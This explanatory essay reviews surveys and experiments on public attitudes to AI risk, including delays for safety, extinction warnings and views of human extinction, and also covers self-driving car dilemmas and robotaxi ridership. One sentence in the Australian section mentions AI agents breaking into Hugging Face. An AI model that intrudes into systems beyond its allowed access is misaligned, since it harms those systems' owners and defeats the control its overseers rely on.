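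Like the poll results, these weights don't show how long a government should delay AI, because no proposal included a number of years, deaths or dollars. To find out how many lives a year's delay would have to save before people accepted it, researchers would need to vary the length of the delay and the number of lives saved. Even then, scope insensitivity could distort the answer.

### Who gives safety more weight?

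Before each set of choices, Lundgren and Tallberg asked whether respondents expected AI in that area to affect them personally. Those who expected an effect also said whether it would be mainly good or bad. In the workplace, policing and warfare, people who expected a bad effect gave safety more weight than people who expected a good one.

The abstract is slightly misleading when it describes the preference for safety as strongest among those who see AI as "personally consequential". The test compared people who expected harm with people who expected benefits, so it did not show that having more at stake makes people more cautious. A translator who expects AI to end her career and a programmer who expects it to double his income both have a lot at stake, but they have opposite reasons to care about the rules.

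Self-interest would explain why the translator gives safety more weight. But she might also dislike AI in general, and so expect it to harm her and everyone else. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the researchers assigned the proposals at random but could not assign people's expectations.

People also gave safety more weight if they saw AI as a risk rather than an opportunity for society, or if they thought its consequences were unpredictable. Some of them may have the same values as the people who chose innovation, just as Ana and Ben value lives equally but disagree about the size of the danger.

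Lundgren and Tallberg found that the effect of a safety purpose differed greatly by social position. It was 8.5 points smaller among 1,632 respondents who had high education, high income and a professional or managerial job than among 6,446 who had none of these. The first group may expect to gain more from innovation, or may feel better able to cope if something goes wrong. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

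A person's general attitude to risk is also related to their support for AI. For *Support for AI Development* (2026), the sociologist Jason Jones has surveyed 11 Americans every day since April 2024 through Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants, and had 8,551 respondents by the end of May 2026. They rate their agreement with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence" from -3 to +3, and their own willingness to take risks from 0 to 10.

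Support for AI was about 0.20 points higher for each extra point of willingness to take risks (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.22). The difference between the two ends of the risk scale is therefore about two points, the same as between a neutral answer and "agree".

This is a correlation, because Jones did not change people's willingness to take risks and then measure the effect on their support for AI, so something else could explain part of the link. Men in his survey supported AI more than women did, with averages of 1.34 and 0.67. If they were also more willing to take risks, the link would partly reflect other differences between men and women. Wealth might also explain part of it, since people with savings can more easily afford both a risky investment and a period of unemployment caused by AI.

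The risk question is also about the respondent's own behaviour. A mountain climber who rates her willingness to take risks at 9 out of 10 accepts danger to herself, but she might be strict about other people's safety. Jones didn't ask how dangerous respondents thought AI was, either. The climber may support AI because she thinks it is safe, in which case her willingness to take risks doesn't explain her support.

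Average support fell from 0.99 in the first 30 days of the survey to 0.46 in the last 30. It fell faster among younger people, which may help explain the conflicting results by age in 2025 and 2026 polls. The average was still positive in May 2026, when nearly two-thirds of Americans told pollsters that AI was moving too fast, so many people seem to want AI to develop further, but more slowly.

### Do warnings about catastrophe distract people?

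Some critics argue that talk of human extinction distracts from harm that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this claim in 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in the United Kingdom in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

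The two political scientists, both at the University of Zurich, used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants saw five of these about existential risk, five about present harms, five about the benefits of AI, or none. Across the three experiments, they rated how capable AI is of causing each kind of outcome, how likely that outcome is within ten years, and how significant its impact would be.

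Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. In the first experiment, people also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points, though the evidence for such a rise was weak in the third. If the headlines had distracted people from present harms, this rating should have fallen.

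One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and with so many tests some results will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The third, larger experiment found no such drop. A big distraction effect therefore looks unlikely, at least right after someone reads a few headlines, but a small one is still possible.

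Participants also didn't have to choose between risks. They could give both extinction and misinformation a nine, but a regulator with ten inspectors has to decide which problem they will work on. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the Zurich findings count against a simple distraction effect in individuals, but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

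Participants thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than an existential catastrophe. A picture caption in the University of Zurich's article about the experiments, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, says that we fear for our jobs more than for our survival. That does not mean people value their jobs more. Someone who thinks AI has a 50% chance of taking her job and a 1% chance of killing her may worry more about the job but would presumably give it up to remove the 1% risk.

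Participants rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of present harms such as bias or job losses, even though they were asked to suppose that each outcome had occurred. This could be scope insensitivity, or some people may have given extinction a low score because they didn't believe it would happen. Either way, a government that based its priorities on these scores could badly misjudge what people would give up to avoid a catastrophe.

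The Zurich headlines changed some beliefs about what AI can do, but participants never had to give up one goal for another. An and Zhu (2026), in *Justifying Privacy Intrusions through AI Policy Trade-offs*, registered an experiment to test whether facing such trade-offs changes people's priorities. Participants rate the importance of three policy objectives, make choices about AI traffic management that trade off features such as safety and data collection, and then rate the objectives again. A control group reads a neutral description instead of making the choices. If only the people who faced the trade-offs rated safety lower afterward, polls that don't mention what people would have to give up for safety would probably be overstating how much they want it.

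## What people say about their own death, other people's deaths and human extinction

A pollster who wants to know how much delay people would accept in return for safety has to tell them how much risk the delay would remove. A team of Australian researchers did this in 2025, and most respondents were willing to wait a very long time. Other researchers have asked how bad human extinction would be, whether preventing it should be a priority, and whether people would like to live for ever. Few of these questions separate fear for one's own life from concern for everyone else's.

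### How long Australians would wait

*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) describes a survey of 933 Australians in which 80% said they would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI to cut the risk of a catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. A majority also supported a 50-year delay.

The 80% would wait ten years to reduce the risk of catastrophe by 4.5 percentage points. Suppose that the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people and that, as Ana and Ben assumed, each year of delay would lead to 8 million deaths because new medicines would arrive later. The ten-year delay would then save 360 million lives on average and lose 80 million. A 50-year delay that achieved the same reduction would lose 400 million lives, more than the 360 million it would save.

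The result also depends on how many people the catastrophe would kill. Noetel mentions biological weapons and nuclear strikes but gives no death toll. If the catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity, the ten-year delay would save only 36 million lives on average, fewer than would be lost because of the delay. Respondents who imagined different death tolls were therefore accepting very different trades.

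A 40-year-old who supports a 50-year delay will probably die before advanced AI arrives. She may be giving up her own chance of a longer life to protect younger people, or she may expect nothing useful from advanced AI and so see no loss in waiting. According to Noetel's description, the question didn't mention cures or other benefits that people would miss during the delay.

When another question did name benefits, half of the respondents would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years. This is hard to explain by self-interest alone. A woman who expects to live another 40 years and cares only about how long she lives should accept the offer, even if the catastrophe would kill her at once. She would have at least a 99% chance of living another 60 years, which gives her an average of at least 59.4.

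The people who refused may have been unwilling to risk other people's lives or those of later generations. They may also have doubted that the risk would be as low as 1%, since only 23% of respondents trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe.

Support for a delay also depends on the risk stated in the survey. In October 2025, the polling company Roy Morgan asked 1,413 Australians whether AI presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades, and 75% said no. Extinction is narrower than catastrophe, but this suggests that many Australians who would accept a ten-year delay if the risk were 5% think the real risk is much lower. They could support the delay in the survey and oppose it in an election without changing their values.

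Noetel gives most attention to a different result, that 94% of respondents expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. He reports that flying kills about 150 people a year and that expert forecasts imply AI is at least 4,000 times riskier, or an average of 600,000 deaths a year. The forecasts he cites put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at between 2% and 12%, so the average reflects a small chance of an enormous number of deaths rather than a steady annual toll.

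Respondents can say they want AI to be as safe as flying without giving anything up. When the researchers asked about a specific delay, most people supported a plan that left a 0.5% (1 in 200) risk. Noetel puts the risk of dying on a commercial flight far lower, at 1 in 30 million. If the same people answered both questions, at least 74% of them wanted aviation-level safety and also supported this plan. They had good reason to prefer a 0.5% risk to a 5% risk, but their support doesn't show that they would accept 0.5% if they could wait longer for a lower risk.

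These answers also predate the time OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) dates the survey's technical report to 26 November 2025.

### Is extinction worse than the deaths of nearly everyone?

The value of reducing extinction risk depends on whether extinction is bad only because it kills everyone alive, or also because it prevents later generations from existing. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested which of these reasons matters more to people, using a sample of about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States.

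In a survey of 183 Americans, 78% said human extinction would be bad. When asked how strongly they felt that humanity needs to prevent it, participants averaged 6.0 on a seven-point scale. They also rated work to reduce the risk as somewhat more important to fund than other areas of government, such as education and health care, though they did not have to choose what to cut. Their average rating was 5.4, where 4 meant equally important.

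For the main experiments, Schubert and colleagues adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst:

- A: There is no catastrophe.
- B: A catastrophe immediately kills 80% of the world's population.
- C: A catastrophe immediately kills everyone.

Parfit had compared peace with nuclear wars that kill 99% or 100% of humanity. The researchers did not specify a cause and lowered 99% to 80% so that participants would find it plausible that humanity could recover.

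Those who ranked A best and C worst then judged whether the difference between A and B was greater than the difference between B and C. In a world of eight billion people, B kills 6.4 billion and C kills 1.6 billion more than B. Someone who counts only these deaths should say the first difference is greater. Someone who cares mostly about humanity's future should choose the second, because humanity can recover from B but not from C. The researchers describe people who choose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

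Parfit thought the second difference was greater but expected most people to choose the first, and most did. In the British sample, 257 people saw the basic version. Of the 213 who ranked the outcomes as expected, only 23% found extinction uniquely bad.

Other participants saw altered versions. In one, the catastrophes killed zebras. In another, they sterilized 80% or 100% of people but killed nobody. In a third, the catastrophes still killed people, but participants were asked to remember the long-term consequences and told that humanity could recover from B. In the last, participants read that humanity, if it survived, would have a very long future without wars, crime or depression.

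The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes as expected.

| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not tested | not tested |
| Unable to have children | 47% | 29% | not tested | not tested |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | not tested | not tested |
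| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate suffering when a catastrophe kills billions, and B involves almost as much suffering as C. When nobody dies, or the victims are zebras, more people think about what is lost for ever. Many also fail to consider the long-term consequences until someone mentions them.

The researchers replicated their study in American and Oxford samples, and both replications confirmed the main result. Only a minority found extinction uniquely bad in the basic version, but a large majority did in the utopian one. The evidence about immediate deaths was weaker. In the American sample, the version about having children raised the share from 19% to 29%, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059). The effect of the zebra version did replicate, but it could also be explained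 by many people valuing zebras as a species more than as individuals.

The researchers may also have hinted at the answer they hoped for by reminding participants to consider the long term. But people who scored higher on a test of careful reasoning were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, which fits the idea that the first answer is often hasty.

The basic result does not show that most people ignore future generations. Someone could believe that losing humanity's future is as bad as 3 billion deaths and still choose the first difference. She would consider the step from B to C as bad as 4.6 billion deaths, which is less than the 6.4 billion in the step from A to B. She would choose the second difference only if she considered the lost future worse than 4.8 billion deaths. The experiment records only whether people judge the loss to be above or below that number.

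For the people above it, extinction is at least as bad as 12.8 billion deaths, 60% more than the number it would cause. Any reduction in the risk of extinction would be worth at least 60% more to them than to someone who counts only the deaths, and possibly far more. Schubert and colleagues cite an earlier estimate by Bostrom that the future could contain at least 10<sup>16</sup> human lives, more than a million for every person now alive.

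Jones's baseline, which gives future generations no weight, is therefore closer to how most people answer when nobody mentions the future. But people who are told that AI will end disease and make everyone rich are hearing something like the utopian version, in which about three-quarters of the British participants found extinction uniquely bad. A more attractive picture of AI's benefits might make them both more eager for AI and more anxious to avoid extinction.

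### Priority without much worry

In April 2023, soon after the open letter calling for a six-month pause, Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 US adults. Supporters of a pause outnumbered opponents two to one, but 72% of respondents said that in their daily lives they worried little or not at all about the negative effects of AI. Fewer than 10% said they worried a lot or more.

One reason is that few people expected AI to cause human extinction soon. Only 9% thought this was at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within 50. When respondents had to pick the most likely cause of human extinction, 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI, fewer than chose an asteroid impact. Forty-eight percent expected AI to do more good than harm, and 31% expected the reverse.

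People can support a pause in AI development without worrying much about AI, just as someone who seldom thinks about house fires may still want a fire brigade. They may also see no point in worrying about something they can't control. Rethink Priorities found that worry was more closely linked to whether people expected AI to do more harm than good than to whether they expected extinction, and suggests that a lost job may be easier to imagine than the end of humanity.

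Questions about "concern" can hide this difference. An earlier YouGov poll found that 18% of Americans were very concerned, and 28% somewhat concerned, that AI might end the human race. Rethink Priorities notes that such an answer could describe how likely respondents think the outcome is, how bad they think it would be, or how anxious they feel. Someone who feels calm and thinks extinction is unlikely but would be terrible has no obvious way to answer.

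Agreement with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority varied widely between groups. Kestin and Soares report that 70% of US voters agreed with it in a July 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, as did about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Among 89 people surveyed both before and after a Harvard event on AI risk, agreement rose from 93% to 96%. People who attend such an event were probably already interested in the risk, so their high initial agreement is weak evidence of what the public thinks.

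Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* follows up on an earlier survey by the institute, in which 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. The researchers asked a new group to explain their answers, and sorted the comments of the 342 people who disagreed by the reasons they gave. One comment could mention several reasons.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
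|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36.0% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of causing harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

Most of these reasons, like Ben's, are beliefs about the danger. Hardly anyone wrote that the risk was real but worth taking for cures or wealth. Even among the few who mentioned benefits, some just disliked pessimism about AI, and others wanted both the benefits and strict control.

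The most common reason, that other problems matter more, is harder to interpret because the statement compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and many people objected to the comparison. Someone who thinks AI is half as dangerous as nuclear war could reject the statement and still want governments to spend a lot on AI safety. Younger people were more likely than older people to give this reason (43% to 28%), and climate change was a common example.

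People's explanations can also be wrong, because someone may dislike the statement first and look for a reason afterwards. The comments date from 2023, when one person pointed out that Apple's Siri could not reliably transcribe his text messages. Fewer people might now say that AI is not yet a threat.

People who think human extinction is more likely may want only slightly more priority given to preventing it. In a 2018 online survey of 395 Americans, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction from any cause was 1% over 50 years and 5% over 100 years. On a scale from 0 to 10, the median respondent rated the priority that the government gave to preventing extinction at 2.5 and the priority it should give at 6.2. The correlation between respondents' estimates of the risk and the priority they wanted was only about 0.18. Nearly 50 respondents commented that they rarely or never thought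 about the subject, so many of the estimates may have been guesses.

Warnings about extinction also seem poor at moving people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The paper suggests that people avoid thoughts of death, underestimate exponential growth, and see no connection between stories of extinction and their own lives.

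As with the Zurich experiments, this doesn't mean that people value their jobs more than their survival. A message test measures how a particular text affects people with particular beliefs, and an unconvincing warning about death can fail to persuade even someone who badly wants to live.

### Living for ever, but without superintelligence

A private individual paid an online polling service to ask Americans unusual questions, and published the results by May 2026. The first question was whether they would choose to live forever "in perfect health and youth" if they could change their minds at any time. 66% said yes, 14% said no and 20% were not sure. Telling people to assume that overpopulation and inequality would not be a problem barely changed the result.

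Fewer people (35%) agreed that technology to greatly extend healthy life should be a top priority for humanity, and another 35% disagreed. A person can want endless youth for herself and still think that governments should deal with poverty or war first.

In the same series, 6% of respondents said building superintelligent AI would be a good idea and 75% said it would be a bad one. If this result and the one about living forever are both accurate for all Americans, at least 41% would like to live forever but think building superintelligence is a bad idea.

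These two views conflict only for someone who believes that superintelligence would help her live longer, which gives her a selfish reason to want it soon. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill her could hold both views because she wants to stay alive. In these polls, 57% of Americans were worried about losing control of AI, slightly more than were worried about job losses and lower wages. For some of them, the two views may not conflict.

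Others may never have connected living for ever with superhuman AI. The question about living for ever offered it as a free choice and did not say what would make it possible. Many people also doubted that superhuman AI was possible. In mid-2025, only 25% thought it would ever exist, and about half a year later 35% did. People who think superintelligence is science fiction have little reason to expect medicine from it, although they can still dislike the idea of trying to build it.

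A researcher could distinguish these explanations by telling a random half of respondents that superintelligence might stop ageing, then asking everyone whether building it is a good idea. If support was much higher in the half who were told, many people had not made the connection. If support was about the same in both halves, they had probably thought of it already or considered the danger too great. Asking respondents how likely superintelligence is to kill them would help to separate these two possibilities.

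The polls are weak evidence for exact percentages. The polling service's terms prevent the author from naming it, which makes its methods hard to check. Respondents answered for gift cards, and the service weighted the results to resemble the US population. Each question had between 200 and 500 respondents, so even a random sample would have a margin of error of about four to seven points for a result near 50%. That is too small to explain a 75% to 6% split, but it could matter for the 35% who made life extension a priority.

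Wording had large effects in the same series. When the author asked whether the world would be better if robots did all unwanted work and everyone could live well while doing whatever they liked, 51% said yes. When the question had magic provide everything instead, 38% did. Twice as many people thought AI that repeatedly improves itself was a good idea (12%) as approved of superintelligence (6%), although researchers expect such AI to be one of the main routes to superintelligence. Some respondents may have been reacting to how the phrases sounded.

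The question about living for ever originally said that people could die whenever they wanted. The polling service also objected to that clause, so the author replaced it with a softer promise that they could change their minds. Some respondents may not have realised that this meant they could still choose to die, and may have said no for that reason.

### A question that would separate the motives

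Visitors to the web page *should we build asi* vote on whether to build a superintelligence with a 90% chance of creating a utopia and a 10% chance of killing every human being. In the utopia, doctors can cure all diseases, people can live as long as they want, and everyone is richer than the richest person alive today. The votes can't represent the public because visitors choose to take part, but the wording makes the benefits and the danger much clearer than a question about whether AI development is "too fast" or "too slow".

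The vote still doesn't separate people's motives. Someone who votes no may fear for their own life or their children's, or may object to a majority imposing a 10% risk on people who voted against it. Someone who votes yes may want to live forever or to end other people's poverty. The vote also offers only one level of risk, so it can't show whether someone who votes no at 10% would vote yes at 1%.

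To separate these motives, researchers could randomly vary who is in danger. One group would consider a risk only to themselves, another a risk only to strangers, and a third a risk to everyone. A typical question might be: "If AI development continues at its present speed, a new treatment will add five years to your life, but the AI has a 1% chance of killing a million strangers. A ten-year delay would remove this risk, but the treatment would come too late for you. Do you support the delay?" Other respondents would see versions with a different risk, a longer or shorter delay, or a treatment that saves strangers instead.

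Suppose half of the respondents accepted a 2% risk of their own death to get the treatment, but support fell to half at only 0.2% when strangers bore the risk. This would suggest that people are about ten times stricter about danger they impose than about danger they accept. If support fell to half at 2% in both groups, the ban on harming strangers would not seem to make people any stricter.

Researchers could use the same design to ask about money. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates, without a survey, that a planner acting for the whole population would give up 70% or more of yearly consumption to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. That figure depends on the model's assumptions about how people value income and survival. To learn what people say they would pay, researchers could describe a tax that every household would owe if a majority voted for it. They would need to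 vary both the amount and the size of the risk reduction between respondents, to check for scope insensitivity. Because nobody could leave the payment to others, a no vote would mean that the respondent didn't think the safety was worth the money, or didn't believe the tax would buy it.

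## Own safety against strangers' safety in self-driving cars

Researchers can use self-driving cars to separate people's concern for themselves from their concern for strangers, because a crash can kill a passenger or a pedestrian. Robotaxis, or driverless taxis, also carry paying passengers in several American cities, so researchers can compare people's fears with what they do.

### Cars that sacrifice their passenger

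Suppose ten pedestrians step in front of a self-driving car that has no time to stop. It can hit them, or it can swerve and kill its only passenger. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) asked Americans what the car should do and whether they would buy one that did it. The paper, published in *Science* in 2016, covers six online surveys from June to November 2015. Each recruited 182 to 451 participants through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Participants earned 25 cents each and may not represent the US population.

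In the first survey, 76% of participants thought it more moral to sacrifice the passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. The second survey varied the number of pedestrians from one to 100. Only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, but approval rose with the number saved, reaching a level similar to that in the first survey.

Participants were much less keen to own a car that minimises total deaths. When they imagined riding with a family member, their median likelihood of buying one was 19 on a scale from 1 to 100, compared with 50 for a car that always protects its passengers. In another survey, participants divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. Killing the passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 when participants considered what they would buy themselves.

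Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, in which each person gains from a choice that leaves everyone worse off if they all make it. A hypothetical town has a million people who ride and walk equally often. Ten times a year, a car there must kill either its one passenger or ten pedestrians. The table shows one resident's yearly risk of dying this way.

| | Other cars protect their passengers | Other cars sacrifice their passengers |
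|---|---|---|
| Her car protects her | 10 in 100,000 | almost 0 |
| Her car sacrifices her | 11 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

She is safer in a car that protects her, whatever the other residents buy. But if they all buy such cars, everyone's risk is 10 in 100,000, ten times what it would be if every car sacrificed its passenger.

A law could solve the problem by requiring every car to minimise deaths. In the invented town it would cut everyone's risk by 90%, so even selfish residents should vote for it. But in the real surveys, average support for enforcing the sacrifice by law was below 50 on a scale from 0 to 100 in every scenario. Support was highest for cars that save ten people, with a 95% confidence interval of 33 to 46. The median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a regulation and 21 with it.

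Participants may have disliked the law because the surveys asked them to imagine being in the car. *Autonomous Vehicles an overview on system, cyber security, risks, issues* (2023) objects that this showed them only one side of the situation. A resident of the invented town who forgets that she is also a pedestrian would notice the 1 in 100,000 that the law adds to her risk but overlook the 10 in 100,000 it removes.

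Bonnefon and colleagues warn that such a law could cause more deaths than it prevents if it put people off self-driving cars that are safer in other ways. If the law would save 90 lives a year and the cars would save another 1,000 by avoiding ordinary crashes, a delay of about five weeks in adopting the cars would lose as many lives as the law saves in a year.

These surveys are a weak guide to what people would do with a real car. Participants spent no money, so the gap between what they approved of and what they said they would buy doesn't measure hypothetical bias, which is the gap between stated and actual choices. The scenarios also made every outcome certain. A real car might have to choose between a 5% chance of killing its passenger and a 40% chance of killing a motorcyclist, and someone who refuses certain death might accept a 5% risk. Bonnefon and colleagues acknowledge that the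 scenarios left out uncertainty and that opinions about such a new issue may change.

Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, came a little closer to real behaviour by putting people in a virtual car. Participants generally spared as many virtual people as possible, and one condition involved self-sacrifice. But they knew they would survive, so the experiment can't show how many would sacrifice themselves in a real car.

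### How much safer must the cars be?

Few passengers will ever be in a self-driving car that can save either them or ten pedestrians but not both, but everyone who takes a robotaxi accepts some risk of a crash. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked 1,745 Americans how safe a ride would have to be for them to accept it. Half answered for a self-driving car and half for a human driver. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that had 10% fewer accidents than the average driver.

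Some of this caution comes from people's confidence in their own driving. The median respondent thought that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. A driver who believes this expects to have 34 accidents for every 100 that an average driver has, while the self-driving car would have 90, so refusing the car makes sense given that belief. Respondents who rated their own driving more highly demanded safer self-driving cars. In a second survey, which used rankings instead of accident rates, the median respondent claimed to be a safer driver than 76% of Americans.

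Shariff and colleagues then tried to correct this overconfidence in an experiment with 1,925 people. They told a random half that most people wrongly think they are better than average at things like driving. On average, those people ranked their own driving 12 percentile points lower than the others ranked theirs. They also required less safety from human drivers, but there was no clear change in the safety they required from a self-driving car, so overconfidence can't be the whole explanation.

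On average, participants in that experiment wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers, but a human driver to be safer than only 68%. Shariff and colleagues attribute the difference to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs as well as a person.

An earlier study in *Risk Analysis* found that the public would accept self-driving cars only if they were about four to five times as safe as human-driven ones, meaning 75% to 80% fewer deaths, according to Security Magazine's *Survey Says Self Driving Cars Should Reduce Traffic Fatalities* (2018). People who demand this may, like Clara, think a death caused by a machine is worse than other deaths. They may also suspect that manufacturers exaggerate their cars' safety, and want a margin for error.

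### The cost of waiting for better cars

High safety standards for self-driving cars can lead to more deaths if people keep driving in the meantime. *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, a 2017 RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, estimates how many more. It models 500 scenarios for how quickly people adopt self-driving cars and how quickly the cars improve. In each scenario, it compares allowing the cars when they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

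Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* reports that allowing the vehicles early saved more lives than waiting, over 15 years in nearly all conditions and over 30 years in every combination tested. The "hundreds of thousands" in the title is the possible difference over 30 years.

A hypothetical country with 40,000 road deaths a year shows how the calculation works. Self-driving cars do half of the driving as soon as the government allows them. With human drivers, that half would cause 20,000 deaths a year. If the government allows the cars now, they are 10% safer than human drivers for the first five years, 50% safer for the next five and 90% safer after that. If it waits, testing alone takes 15 years to make them 90% safer.

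| Years | Lives saved by allowing the cars now | Lives saved by waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 6 to 10 | 50,000 | 0 |
| 11 to 15 | 90,000 | 0 |
| 16 to 20 | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| Total | 240,000 | 90,000 |

Allowing the cars now saves 150,000 more lives than waiting. Using the cars before they are 90% safer saves 60,000 of these. The other 90,000 depend on the assumption that cars improve faster when more of them are on the road. If testing alone could make them 90% safer after ten years, waiting would save 180,000 lives.

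The example also assumes that people would use the early cars. If only 11% of driving switched to them in the first five years, in line with the survey by Shariff and colleagues, they would save 2,200 lives in that period instead of 10,000. Having fewer of these cars on the road would also slow their improvement, which is the larger danger.

Early crashes could also put people off self-driving cars for longer. Shariff and colleagues cite polls by the American Automobile Association (AAA) in which the share of Americans too afraid to ride in one rose from 63% in October 2017 to 73% in April 2018. They attribute the growing distrust partly to fatal crashes involving Uber and Tesla vehicles. In the invented country, allowing the cars now would save fewer lives than waiting if they did less than about 19% of the driving throughout the 20 years, even if they improved just as fast.

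Some people would reject the early cars even if they accepted every number in the example. In each of the first five years, the cars would kill 18,000 people, compared with 20,000 if humans drove. Some of the 18,000 would have survived with human drivers. Anyone who considers a death caused by a machine at least 12% worse than one caused by a human driver would see those five years as a loss. The calculation counts every death equally, which is a moral choice that can't be justified by arithmetic.

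### Fear and ridership

Most Americans say they would be afraid or uncomfortable riding in a driverless car. In January 2025, 61% of US drivers told AAA they were afraid to ride in one, down from 66% a year earlier (F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech*, 2025). The share who would trust the car rose from 9% to 13% (Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*). A February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults found that 71% would be uncomfortable riding in one and 7% would be extremely or very comfortable (Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, 2026).

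Over roughly the same period, ridership at Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, grew tenfold. It rose from 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to 500,000 by March 2026, according to *Waymo*, an article on the Greek news site Liberal.gr. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that the company completed 1.53 million rides in California in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier.

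Ridership could have grown tenfold with only people who were already comfortable riding, so the growth doesn't show that frightened people are riding anyway. In the Pew survey, 23% of adults said they would be at least somewhat comfortable. Among 2.2 million adults, that would be about 500,000 people, enough to account for all of Waymo's rides in March if each took one a week.

The number of rides also depends on where the cars operate. Waymo expanded to seven new cities in the year before March 2026, which gave people there who were already willing to ride the chance to do so. In California, Waymo gave 3% fewer rides in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and Hubbard links the weak summer to a pause in freeway trips. Both the earlier growth and this drop are therefore weak evidence of how much people trust or fear the cars.

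Survey estimates of how many Americans have tried a robotaxi differ. The Pew survey found 5%, but a 2026 study by the car-services company Cox Automotive found 18%, according to Scripps News' *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*. The Cox figure looks too high because 18% of American adults is nearly 50 million people, and at 500,000 rides a week Waymo would need almost two years to give each of them one ride.

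People who have ridden in self-driving cars like them more. In the Pew survey, 40% of riders said they would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of everyone else. But people who already felt comfortable were more likely to ride in one, so there would be a gap even if the ride changed nobody's mind.

The Cox study asked riders directly whether their views had changed, and 83% said riding had improved their opinion of self-driving cars (Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds*, 2026). This is better evidence that experience reassures people, though it covers only those willing to try. Among people who had never taken a robotaxi, 61% were uncomfortable without a human driver and 64% wanted the car to be "significantly safer" than one. They might react quite differently to a ride. Researchers could test this by offering free rides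 to a random half of a group of nervous volunteers and later comparing the two halves, although the most frightened people would probably not volunteer.

Waymo's crash record suggests that its cars already meet the standards people set in surveys, at least for injuries. Waymo reports that its cars drove more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, with 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or worse. They had about three of these serious crashes, compared with the 58 the company would have expected from human drivers.

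These are the company's own comparisons, but independent evidence supports them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than among human drivers (Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities*, 2026). Waymo had a higher rate than human drivers in only one of the four cities, Austin. Its record also comes entirely from urban roads that the company had mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), so it may not apply elsewhere.

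Deaths are much harder to compare, because human drivers in the United States would cause only about three in 270 million miles. That is too few to tell a slightly safer car from a much safer one. Shariff and colleagues cite a RAND estimate that it would take billions of miles to measure how safe self-driving cars are compared with human drivers.

A good safety record doesn't necessarily reassure the people who live near the cars. In a poll by SAVE-US, a group that campaigns for stricter rules, 36% of people in Austin, 25% in Dallas and 22% in Houston considered self-driving vehicles safe (FOX 7 Austin's *Poll*). Waymo operates in all three cities. Austin had the most trusting residents, but it was the only place where the insurance institute had found that Waymo crashed more often than human drivers.

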